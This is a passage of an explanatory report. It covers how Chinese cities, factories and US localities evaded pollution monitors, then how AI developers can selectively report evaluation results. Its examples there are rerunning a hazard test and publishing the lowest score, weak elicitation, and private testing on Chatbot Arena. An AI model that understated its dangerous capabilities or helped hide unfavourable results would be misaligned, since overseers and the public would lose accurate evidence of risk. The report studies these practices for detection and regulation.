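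The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it should be read as one. Its benchmark is the benefit of real-time monitoring, not the benefit of transferring the stations to companies. In the cleaner half of cities, the equivalent estimate was slightly negative and far too imprecise to be useful. The result suggests only that dirty cities that bought from their operators may have lost an improvement about as large as the average gain from real-time monitoring.

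### Other explanations for the contracts

The contracts paid for more monitoring, which might have helped cities find polluters and clean their air. To test this, the researchers compared cities that bought from their own operator with cities that bought in the same month from one of the other five companies. Reported PM2.5 fell about 8 percent more in the first group, and the satellite estimate again showed no change. If the purchases had cleaned the air, both groups should have benefited.

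Cities also chose when to sign contracts, and with whom. A city might have rewarded a company that was already producing low readings, in which case the readings would have fallen before the contract and the study would understate the effect. Or a company might have kept its readings high until it received a contract, which would exaggerate the effect. The researchers found no unusual change in the readings in either direction before contracts were signed. They also doubt that a private company would try to extort a Chinese city government, which could report it to Beijing.

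The contracts increased at once, which doesn't fit well with the innocent explanation that officials got to know the company working in their city, since familiarity would probably grow gradually. Familiarity also wouldn't explain why reported pollution fell without any change in the satellite data, although it could have made collusion easier.

The handover has no single date because companies took control of the stations at different points between January and October 2016. When the researchers used only data from 2017 and 2018, the drop in PM2.5 grew to about 7 percent. The drop in PM10 stayed at about 4 percent but was no longer statistically significant.

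The study acknowledges that it cannot fully rule out bias from the way cities chose their contracts. The evidence that some cities and operators colluded is still good, because collusion would explain the extra contracts, the lower readings and the reduced enforcement, and no single innocent explanation accounts for all three. The evidence is much less precise about how many cities colluded and how much pollution they hid.

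### Cameras, cross-checks and manual samples

By 2020 the national centre had put four cameras with automatic image recognition at each of its 1,436 air stations, two around the sampling equipment and two in the control room. Hou (2020), in *Watchdog strengthens monitoring protection*, reports that unauthorised entry or an interruption in the data sets off an alarm. More than 50 people in Beijing watch the readings and compare them with those of other stations and with satellite data.

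The cameras make it riskier to put cotton in a sampler, though an official in Xi'an avoided an earlier set of cameras by carrying the equipment out of view. Cross-checks work best against crude tampering. If one station's readings drop by 41 percent while its neighbours' readings rise, the tampering is easy to spot, but a 5 percent understatement is well within the normal differences between stations. An understatement is even harder to detect if the same company runs every national station in the city and all their readings drift downwards together.

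The centre also collects manual samples at each station on five days spread over the year. Staff run three sampling devices for 23 hours, and the centre accepts the results only if the sample weights agree. It then compares them with the automatic readings. This is an independent test of the analyser, but the maintenance companies' staff set up the devices. If they knew about tampering, they could make sure it stopped for those five days.

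Other rules restrict how companies deal with cities. Maintenance staff may discuss only approved subjects with local governments. They may not accept gifts, use official cars, or use their position to sell their company's products or seek environmental projects. If an employee is punished for breaking the Communist Party's rules on official conduct, the company loses 10 percent of its fee.

The head of the centre told Hou that nobody could falsify data without the centre discovering it. He cited the Linfen case as proof that the system worked, but discovery in that case took a year. The rules Hou describes restrict individual employees' behaviour and include no mention of a ban on a company bidding for contracts in the cities it monitors. Fisman and colleagues suggest such a ban as a possible remedy but warn that it might discourage companies from bidding to run the stations at all. They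 did not study the second round of contracts, from 2019 to 2021, because the pandemic had changed officials' priorities.

### Checking the monitors at plants

Plants can collude with contractors too. The environmental bureau in Tangshan, a steel-making city in Hebei province, found that a steel company had fabricated pollution data with an outside monitoring company, according to Sixth Tone's *12 Arrested in Hebei for Fabricating Emission Data*. A plant chooses and pays its own contractor, so the conflict of interest is more direct than at a city station.

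Regulators have responded by monitoring the monitoring equipment itself. Shanxi province's 2024 rules on automatic monitoring define a plant's monitoring equipment to include cameras, access controls, remote quality checks, and meters for water and electricity use. The meters are particularly useful because they can show whether a plant was operating while its chimney readings were missing. Karplus and colleagues could not determine this for the long gaps they found in their study of coal plants.

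*Monitoring by Monitoring* (2026) examines a data quality control system that the government added to CEMS as a form of third-party auditing. Reported concentrations rose after its introduction, which suggests that plants had been understating their emissions. They later fell, and the air around the plants improved measurably. The improvement in air quality is important evidence because the plants could have lowered their own readings by finding a new way to cheat.

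This resembles what happened when the city stations reported automatically, except that the plants were already sending their readings straight to the government. Substantial falsification had evidently continued despite direct transmission, and checking the instruments reduced it.

A randomised trial could better isolate the effect of such checks. BFI China describes a project in which plants receive a device for detecting manipulated monitors in random order. Because the order is random, a difference in reported emissions between plants with the device and those still waiting for it would be hard to attribute to anything but the device. The researchers plan to measure the effect on production and emissions, but the project description gives no results.

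### Penalties for false data

Detection deters falsification only if the penalty is large enough. For plants it was historically lower than the penalty for exceeding a limit, as Karplus and colleagues note. Suppose that V is the fine for exceeding the limit, F is the fine for falsifying data and p is the chance that the regulator discovers the falsification. A plant that is going to exceed the limit can report honestly and pay V, or falsify its readings and risk paying both fines. Falsifying is cheaper on average if:

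p × (F + V) < V

If F is half of V, the plant saves money by lying unless the regulator catches it at least two thirds of the time.

According to a Reuters report on NDTV, laws that took effect in 2015 made falsifying monitoring data as serious a crime as causing the pollution, but few prominent prosecutions had followed by the time of the Xi'an verdict in 2017. The suspicious coal plant readings from the summer of 2014 predate those laws.

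The Xi'an verdict also settled that physical tampering can count as disrupting a computer information system. The court convicted the officials of this offence for blocking a sampler with cotton. It reasoned that the sampler was an integral part of an automatic system for collecting and sending data, so blocking it made the system malfunction. The court relied on a judicial interpretation that covers interference with sampling if it severely distorts the data. The Supreme People's Court has since made the verdict a guiding case for other courts. The requirement of severe distortion would be harder to apply to an operator that tolerates an understatement of a few percent than to a station that suddenly reports half as much pollution as its neighbours.

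China's Ecological and Environmental Code, in force since 15 August 2026, explicitly prohibits several kinds of falsification. They include interfering with sampling, substituting samples, altering monitoring conditions, conducting sham monitoring and fabricating records, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). Much of this was already illegal. Earlier national rules on falsified data covered blocked and sprayed inlets and applied to private monitoring companies as well as government bureaus.

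In September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem, and the ministry announced a national campaign against it. Agencies must first inspect themselves and list the problems they find. The authorities will then make sure the agencies correct those problems, and will use spot checks to look for any that concealed problems or only pretended to fix them.

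## Pollution moved to places and times that are not measured

Putting cotton in a sampler makes its readings false, but a city can also improve its figures while every reading stays true, by cleaning the air around its stations and neglecting the rest. Each reading then matches the air that entered the instrument, but the readings are not representative, because their average is not close to the average over all the places and hours that matter. Accurate instruments can mislead in this way if officials or plant managers know where and when the measurements take place.

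Suppose that pollution is N in the areas near a city's stations, which make up a share s of the city, and F everywhere else. Then:

city average = s × N + (1 − s) × F

The stations measure pollution only in the areas near them. Suppose those areas make up 10 percent of a city and pollution is 80 micrograms per cubic meter everywhere, so the official figure matches the city's true average. If officials then cut pollution near the stations to 60 and do nothing elsewhere, the official figure falls by 25 percent, but the true average falls by only 2.5 percent, to 78. The same calculation applies to time, using the share of hours in which someone is measuring instead of the share of the city near a station.

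### Cleaning up around the stations

The ministry tried to choose representative sites. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) reports that when 177 cities got their first stations in the third wave of automation, the ministry considered buildings, traffic and seasonal winds in picking each spot in the main urban area. But a city's performance depended on the average reading across its stations, so once they were in place, officials had a reason to treat those spots differently from the rest of the city.

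To find out whether they did, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite-based estimates of PM2.5 from 2008 to 2017. They compared areas within 3 kilometres of a station with areas farther away, before and after automation:

effect = change in ln N − change in ln F

Before automation, pollution near the monitoring stations followed a similar trend to pollution farther away. Afterwards, it fell by 3.2 percent near the stations relative to the areas farther away.

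The cities were fairly open about how they did this. In a 2025 summary of the study, Yang and colleagues report finding 121 documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near the stations, such as limits on coal use, dust suppression and traffic restrictions. Satellites also became 10.1 percent less likely to detect heat from industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a station, relative to areas without one. The air near the stations became more humid, which suggests that someone was spraying water. The humidity data can't show whether the water was used to wash nearby streets, which removes dust that people would otherwise breathe, or sprayed at the air intake, which mainly changes the reading.

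The gap was larger in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system. Officials who could no longer alter the figures may have turned to the next easiest method. Another possible explanation is that these cities had more pollution to clean up around their stations, since Greenstone and colleagues had found that the cities with the largest understatements were also dirtier. The gap was also larger where city leaders had better prospects of promotion and where the public took less part in environmental issues.

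It is less clear that pollution moved from one place to another. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in pollution shrank steadily with distance from the stations and approached zero beyond about 120 kilometres. If factories had simply shifted their production outwards, pollution should have risen at some distance from the stations, so uneven cleanup describes this pattern better than relocation.

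A gap of 3.2 percent is also small. PM2.5 averaged about 45 micrograms per cubic meter between 2015 and 2017 at the stations in the cities Axbard and Deng studied, so the gap there would be about 1.4 micrograms. Automation had corrected a far larger error in reported PM10.

### Why total pollution could still fall

Axbard and Deng reached a more favourable conclusion about the new stations. They matched 55,000 records of environmental penalties and orders in the 177 third-wave cities from 2010 to 2017 to the locations of about 36,000 industrial firms. After the stations arrived, a firm within 10 kilometres of one became about 60 percent more likely to face action over air pollution, relative to firms farther away in the same city. La Nauze and Tan (2024), in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, reproduced the main result. They give the published estimate as a rise of 0.33 percentage points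 on an average of 0.46, which is closer to 70 percent than 60.

Enforcement also became better targeted. After the stations arrived, cities acted more often and more severely against heavy polluters. They began stepping up enforcement in dry periods, when less rain washed particles out of the air. Enforcement against water and solid waste pollution did not change.

Axbard and Deng measured the effect on a whole city's air by using the ministry's rules, which set the number of stations for each city according to its population and urban area. They compared cities just above a cut-off, which got an extra station, with very similar cities just below it. This comparison and two other methods gave consistent results. Each additional station raised the number of enforcement actions by about 20 percent and lowered pollution across the city by about 3 percent.

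The table compares the two designs.

| | Yang and colleagues | Axbard and Deng |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | All three waves of automation | 177 cities that got their first stations in the third wave |
| Pollution measure | Satellite-based PM2.5 in small grid cells | Satellite aerosol optical depth, averaged over the whole city |
| Main comparison | Areas near stations against areas farther away | Cities with more stations against cities with fewer |
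| Result | 3.2 percent lower near stations | About 3 percent lower for each additional station |

The similar percentages are a coincidence. Yang and colleagues measured the difference between pollution near the stations and elsewhere in a city, from which we can learn little about the total change. A gap of 3.2 percent would appear if pollution fell by 3.2 percent near the stations and stayed the same elsewhere. It would also appear if pollution fell by 8 percent near them and 5 percent elsewhere, or if it stayed the same near them and rose by 3.3 percent elsewhere. Axbard and Deng measured the total change, so we can't tell from their result where the cleanup happened.

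Enforcement records also show cities concentrating on the areas near stations. This can lower total pollution because the smoke from a factory 2 kilometres from a station drifts over the rest of the city too, so closing or upgrading the factory helps people who live far from any station. Adding stations also means that more factories are close enough to be targeted.

The studies' findings are not fully consistent. Yang and colleagues also estimated the effect of automation on whole cities and found a small, statistically insignificant decrease. One possible reason is that most cities in the first two waves already had stations, so automation reduced manipulation of their data but did not extend monitoring to many new districts. The third-wave cities had had no stations. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

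Cleaning the air near stations first is not necessarily bad policy. The third-wave cities had an average urban area of 47 square kilometres, and a circle with a radius of 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres. The areas around two or three stations could therefore cover much of the urban area, where cleaner air benefits the most people. Yang and colleagues object that this approach favours richer, urban residents over rural ones. This approach also makes the official figures overstate progress across the whole city.

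### Waste released in the rain

Zhao and Yuan (2026) found in *Pollution in the Rain* that Chinese factories release untreated wastewater during heavy rain to get around automatic stations that monitor rivers day and night.

River stations measure chemical oxygen demand (COD), which indicates how much oxygen the pollutants in the water would use up. If the concentration passes a limit, an alarm prompts officials to inspect the factories upstream. Rain makes this limit much easier to meet because it increases the flow of the river. The amount of COD that factories can add without setting off the alarm is:

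spare capacity = limit × flow − COD already in the river

Suppose the limit for COD is 20 grams per cubic metre, and each second the river carries 10 cubic metres of water and 150 grams of COD from other sources. Factories can then add 50 grams a second without exceeding the limit. If rain triples the flow and adds no COD, they can add 450 grams a second, nine times as much.

Zhao and Yuan used daily readings from 147 automatic stations between 2014 and 2019 to study how water pollution changed around days with more than 15 millimetres of rain. Chemical oxygen demand (COD) fell after the rain where there was little industry upstream, as dilution would predict, but rose where there were many polluting firms upstream. The firms did not increase production on rainy days. They stored untreated wastewater in tanks during dry weather and released it when it rained.

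Rain also washes dirt off streets and fields and stirs up old pollution, and industrial areas might have more of both. Zhao and Yuan ran several analyses to rule this out. The most convincing evidence comes from central government inspections, which would not affect runoff from fields. The rise in COD after rain shrank sharply when inspectors were in the area and returned to its earlier level within a month of their departure.

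They estimate that factories release about 75,000 tons of COD a year in this way, enough to cancel 43 percent of the reduction the government wanted from industry between 2016 and 2020. The estimate is rough, but even half that amount would seriously undercut the planned reduction.

The river stations worked correctly throughout, and the researchers used their readings to discover the practice. The weakness was in the alarm, which responds to the concentration of COD but not to how much water is flowing past. Multiplying the two would give the total amount of COD in the river and make a large release much harder to hide. Zhao and Yuan recommend continuous monitoring at each factory's discharge pipe. That would remove the advantage of discharging in the rain, but if factories owned the instruments, it would bring back the problems of chimney monitors.

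### Night-time emissions and month-long inspections

Factories can also pollute at night, when human inspectors are least likely to notice. *Disguised Pollution* (Agarwal, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that in Chinese districts with many factories, sulphur dioxide readings rise by 10.8 percent four hours after sunset. The estimate accounts for each city's usual pattern over the day, which should remove much of the natural increase that occurs when still night air traps pollution near the ground.

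The stations keep recording after dark, so these factories were presumably avoiding inspectors and neighbours, who can see smoke in daylight. As with the river stations, the data contained signs of the evasion, but enforcement did not depend on the data.

Central inspections are another case in which polluters knew roughly when they needed to cut emissions. Between December 2015 and late 2017, teams from Beijing spent about a month in each province, punishing more than 29,000 companies and holding almost 18,000 officials accountable. Karplus and Wu studied the air around 973 coal plants in 89 cities, using data from the nearest ambient station because few plants had chimney data from before the inspections. Sulphur dioxide fell by 22 to 24 percent (25 to 27 log points) during the inspections.

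Plants achieved this mainly by using equipment they already had. About 80 percent of the firms had scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from chimney gas. Changes in nitrogen oxides, which roughly track a plant's output, suggest that plants also cut production by 3 to 7 percent during the inspections. They then produced 3 to 6 percent more than usual for nearly six months, so some of the pollution was only delayed.

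Sulphur dioxide gradually rose again after the inspectors left, and by 24 to 36 weeks later the improvement was no longer detectable. It rose faster around plants owned by the national or provincial government, and city regulators found those plants harder to control. The stations were sending their readings to Beijing in real time throughout, but readings deter polluters only if someone acts on them. Karplus and Wu wonder why the ministry, which could see pollution rising again, did not prevent it.

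Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China* that the inspections had a lasting effect on PM10 and sulphur dioxide across whole cities, though much less on other pollutants. This partly differs from Karplus and Wu's conclusion, and the difference might come from sources other than power plants, such as small workshops that closed for good. Karplus and Wu's data are more informative about the coal plants because they come from the station nearest each plant.

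In her doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections* (2023), Mengying Wu found that a second round of inspections, two years after the first, had weaker effects as plants learned how seriously to take the campaign.

### The same behaviour in the United States

American polluters and local governments respond to monitoring schedules too. Under the federal Clean Air Act, some monitors take a sample only once every six days, on a predictable cycle. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air in these areas is significantly worse on the other five days. The weather and the working week are unlikely to explain the difference, because neither follows a six-day cycle.

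The difference comes from lower pollution on monitored days, especially when an area is at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issue more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments help coordinate the reductions. The American Economic Association's summary of the study links the areas with the largest gaps to the mining and wood products industries.

Some local governments in the United States also seem to switch monitors off when they expect bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) compared gaps in the data with the governments' own pollution alerts, which show when officials expected high readings. A monitor in Jersey City, which officials may have shut down deliberately during a traffic jam in 2013, took 33 percent fewer samples on alert days. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors across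 the country and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Some of these gaps may not be deliberate, since a heatwave can cause both smog and equipment failures.

### Which remedies would help

Better security on the instruments would have prevented almost none of this. At most, it would have made monitors harder to switch off. Locks, cameras and direct transmission protect a reading between the air intake and the government's computer, but they don't affect the air a few kilometres away or what a factory does after the inspectors leave. An independently owned monitor has the same limitation when its location is known, as the American embassy's was.

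Random timing helps where measurement is intermittent. A typical 300-megawatt coal unit saves about 84,000 yuan a day at full output by switching off its sulphur dioxide controls. If inspectors come every sixth day on a known schedule, the plant can switch the controls off on the other five days without risk, however large the fine. If they come on one day in six at random, switching the controls off loses the plant money on average once the fine exceeds about 504,000 yuan. This only works if the plant can't turn the controls back on when inspectors arrive, and if the timing is unpredictable over the whole year. Beijing's teams made unannounced visits to firms, but only during a month when every plant in the province knew they were there.

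Where stations already run continuously, random timing adds nothing and wider coverage is more useful. Axbard and Deng's results suggest that each new station brings more factories under scrutiny. Similarly, in the United States, *Changes in the Temporal Targeting of the U.S. National Ambient Air Quality Standards* links new monitors near coal plants to lower sulphur dioxide emissions. This is a correlation, and the same plants also faced a stricter standard. Yang and colleagues recommend mobile monitors and cheap micro-monitors. Officials can't clean up around a mobile monitor in advance if they don't know its route.

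Satellites cover the areas between stations, which let Yang and colleagues detect the uneven cleanup. They are much less useful for detecting pollution that has shifted to other times, because the satellite measures of particles in these studies need sunlight and clear skies, so they miss emissions at night.

Another option is to exclude some stations from officials' evaluations. About half of the 177 Chinese cities already have one such station, a "background" station outside the urban area. Axbard and Deng found suggestive evidence of less manipulation at these stations. However, most of them are in scenic areas, so even accurate readings may not represent the air that most residents breathe.

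## How AI test results can be reported selectively

Selective reporting means choosing which tests, runs or results to disclose so that the published results look better than the full set. Anyone who obtains the test logs can prove that a score was altered, but selectively reported scores all come from tests that really took place. Similarly, a Chinese city that cleaned only the air around its monitoring stations could publish accurate readings and still mislead people about the rest of the city. AI developers have more freedom than such a city because they choose the test as well as what to test.

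Developers want high scores on commercial benchmarks, such as sets of programming problems, because high scores attract customers. But on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a low score is more convenient for the developer, because a high one may oblige it to add safeguards or delay the release.

### The choices a developer controls

| Choice | What the developer decides | How it can improve the picture |
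|---|---|---|
| Tests | Which evaluations to run | Skip a test that would probably go badly |
| Model version | Which of several versions to test | Test one version and release another |
| Elicitation | How hard to draw out a capability | Give the model no tools and little time on a hazard test |
| Runs | How many times to repeat a test | Repeat it until a run goes well |
| Scores | Which results to publish | Leave out the unfavourable ones |
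| Timing | When to test and when to publish | Test before the last stage of training, or publish after the release |

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which means how testers draw out its abilities. Methods include giving the model more computation per answer, better prompts, software tools or extra training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. At least one developer has reported "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task, it scores 20 percent with one attempt per task and 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, with five independent attempts. Both figures are accurate, but only the second shows what an attacker who keeps trying could get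 from the model.

Developers have felt pressure to find that their models are not dangerous. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally required the company to slow down if a model crossed certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked such capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

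### Choosing the lowest of 20 runs

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it scores 45 percent or less on a hazard test. The model's true average is 50 percent, but its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points because a language model's output is partly random. A single run has about an 11 percent chance of meeting the limit.

The developer can improve those odds by running the test repeatedly and publishing only the lowest score. If the runs are independent and normally distributed, then on average:

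lowest score = 50 − 4 × e(n)

The term e(n) is how many standard deviations the lowest of n runs falls below the mean, on average. For 20 runs it is 1.87, so the lowest score averages about 42.5. The chance that at least one of n runs meets the limit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the 11 percent chance that a single run does.

| Runs | Average lowest score | Chance that at least one run meets the limit |
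|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 11% |
| 5 | 45.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 43.8 | 67% |
| 20 | 42.5 | 89% |
| 50 | 41.0 | More than 99% |

Running the test 20 times does not make the model any less dangerous. If the developer had to publish the average of all 20 runs, rerunning the test would no longer help, because that average has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points and would almost never fall to 45.

A normal distribution is a reasonable assumption for a score based on many questions, but the independence of the runs is more doubtful. If something raises or lowers all the scores together, they differ less from each other, and the developer gains less by choosing the lowest. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the lowest of 20 would average 44.7, which still meets the limit. The 4 points must also be the spread between repeated runs of the same test. A margin of error that reflects which questions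 were on the test would overstate what a developer can gain by repeating it.

Choosing among versions of a model works in the same way, but versions built from the same base tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less scope for a lucky result. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimates that, in its examples, choosing the best of 27 related versions gave as much scope for luck as choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions were.

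### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from the best-documented case of selective reporting, which involves the commercial leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry method, which accounts for the strength of each opponent.

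In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Google had ten private versions on the site between January and March of that year, while academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

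To see how much a company could gain from multiple submissions, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores could easily be chance. That is correct, but a company exploits chance differences when it keeps the best of many scores. Each copy's margin was about 21 points either way. If those are 95 percent margins, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

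LMArena gives a lower estimate of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible because scores become more precise as votes accumulate. LMArena also rejected the researchers' simulation, which used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. The simulated gain deserves little weight anyway, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

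The operators added that their rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. They published only the scores of models that companies later released. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this did not address the main problem, which was that companies could choose the best of dozens of versions and leave the other scores unpublished.

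The operators' best argument is that the advantage fades, because visitors keep voting on a model after its release and the new votes gradually correct a lucky score. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the operators promised to label its scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A hazard score in a safety report gets no such correction unless someone repeats the test. Private testing can also help a company find a version that is really better or less dangerous. Choosing that version is not selective reporting if the company releases the version it tested.

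Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on the leaderboard matched the one available to customers. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

### How widespread selection is on benchmarks

These cases do not show that selection generally distorts commercial benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares nine benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published a score with ten for which none had. If developers were training for particular benchmarks or publishing only flattering results, their models should have looked more capable on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant (average p-value of 0.22). But with only 19 benchmarks, the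 comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A missing score doesn't prove that a model did badly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report results on MMLU and MATH-500. The best models get nearly everything right on these older tests, so the scores are little help in telling which model is better. Developers may also leave out a test because of its cost or because the result doesn't suit their marketing, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

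### What safety reports leave out

There is less evidence on dangerous-capability tests, and it mostly concerns missing information. Developers describe these tests in the model reports, or system cards, that they publish with new models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of them independently graded each test against a published checklist, and they sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

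Of the 23 criteria applied from the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and seven were met by none. No report gave full details of elicitation, an example question, or a concrete statement of what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. The checklist is demanding, since a report that falls short on any criterion is considered to lack enough information for independent scrutiny. None of the three would pass.

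The format of a test can affect whether a new model appears more capable than an earlier one. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on problems about virology laboratory work, using questions with a single correct answer. Both models scored 59 percent, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. SecureBio, which created the test, later tried both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. The reassuring result therefore depended on the easier format. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so there is no reason to suspect that OpenAI chose the format to get that result.

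The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test. Even so, readers of the original report could not tell that the model performed at about the level of experts.

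The three reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Some other developers published no report, or too little for a useful comparison. The results therefore overstate how open the industry was, and reporting practices may have changed since.

This means that readers could not have noticed if a developer had hidden a bad result, though it does not prove that any developer did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about public information in general, which rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. It adds that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. A more complete report would not entirely solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) acknowledges that a report can score well for completeness while omitting information that exists only in internal records,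 which probably include the number of discarded runs.

The clearest dispute over timing and model versions involves Google. In February 2026 the company updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. When the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that those for Gemini 3 Pro still applied. Google later said it had run additional safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model report, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Gallagher calls this explanation likely but not established.

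### What disclosure laws require

Three American states have passed laws on reporting by AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with its AI Act.

| Rules | Start | What the developer must supply | Do they reach unpublished results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Public summaries of risk assessments and their results | Only summaries about internal use, sent to the state |
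| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same kind of public summaries | Only assessments of internal use, sent to the state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Public summaries and an annual independent audit | Yes, if the auditor needs them |
| EU code of practice | Enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office | Yes, all relevant evaluation results |

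The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only a summary of test results. A developer that ran a test 20 times and summarised only the lowest score might be breaking the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the state would first have to find out about the other 19 runs. Its best source would probably be an employee, since the law protects staff who report violations. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

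New York's transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Like California, New York exempts assessments of internal use from public disclosure, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. Neither state requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the main new feature in Illinois.

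The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks compliance with the act's transparency rules. The act does not specifically require anyone to request the logs of every run, which could reveal that the developer published only the lowest score.

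The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most extensive written reporting requirements. Developers that sign it must give the AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant" to understanding the most serious risks, explain how they elicited the model's capabilities, and compare scores across versions and test settings. They must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

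These duties cover most of the choices in the first table. The code also requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of understating a capability. But the developer decides which results are relevant and draws the random samples itself, so the AI Office still has to trust the developer about which results exist. Developers can also choose not to sign the code and instead show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

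### Why a discontinuity test is rarely possible

Economists found manipulation in the Chinese cities' figures by checking whether they clustered near a threshold, but there are far too few AI safety results to do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the published frameworks of twelve developers. If each developer released five models a year and reported one hazard score per model, collecting 500 scores would take more than eight years. A similar test needed about that many to work well in simulations. Even then, the scores would come from different tests with different limits.

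Many limits have no numerical value. California's law, for example, defines one catastrophic risk as "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological or other weapon. Scores cannot cluster below such a limit, and a developer can argue about whether a given score amounts to expert level.

xAI is an exception. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it was presumably the rate of lying, since that is what the limit concerned. A score one point below the limit is what selection might produce, but one score is not a pattern. xAI could also have trained the model until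 it passed, in the same way that a coal plant can adjust its pollution controls to stay just within a limit.

Outsiders can still work out how much selection a published score would have required. Yang and Chen did this for an older leaderboard by calculating how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before a model's lead stopped being statistically significant. Of 394 leads over the next-ranked model, 391 were too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one version. One third-ranked model's lead remained significant if the developer had tested two versions, but not if it had tested three.

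The same reasoning applies to the hazard test. If the model's true average is 50 percent, a developer would need about 33 runs on average to get a score of 42.5 percent or lower, which is practical for many tests, but more than 11,000 to get 35 percent or lower. A published score far below the limit is therefore very unlikely to be a lucky run, although weak elicitation could still have produced it.

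## What a tamper-resistant evaluation pipeline would do

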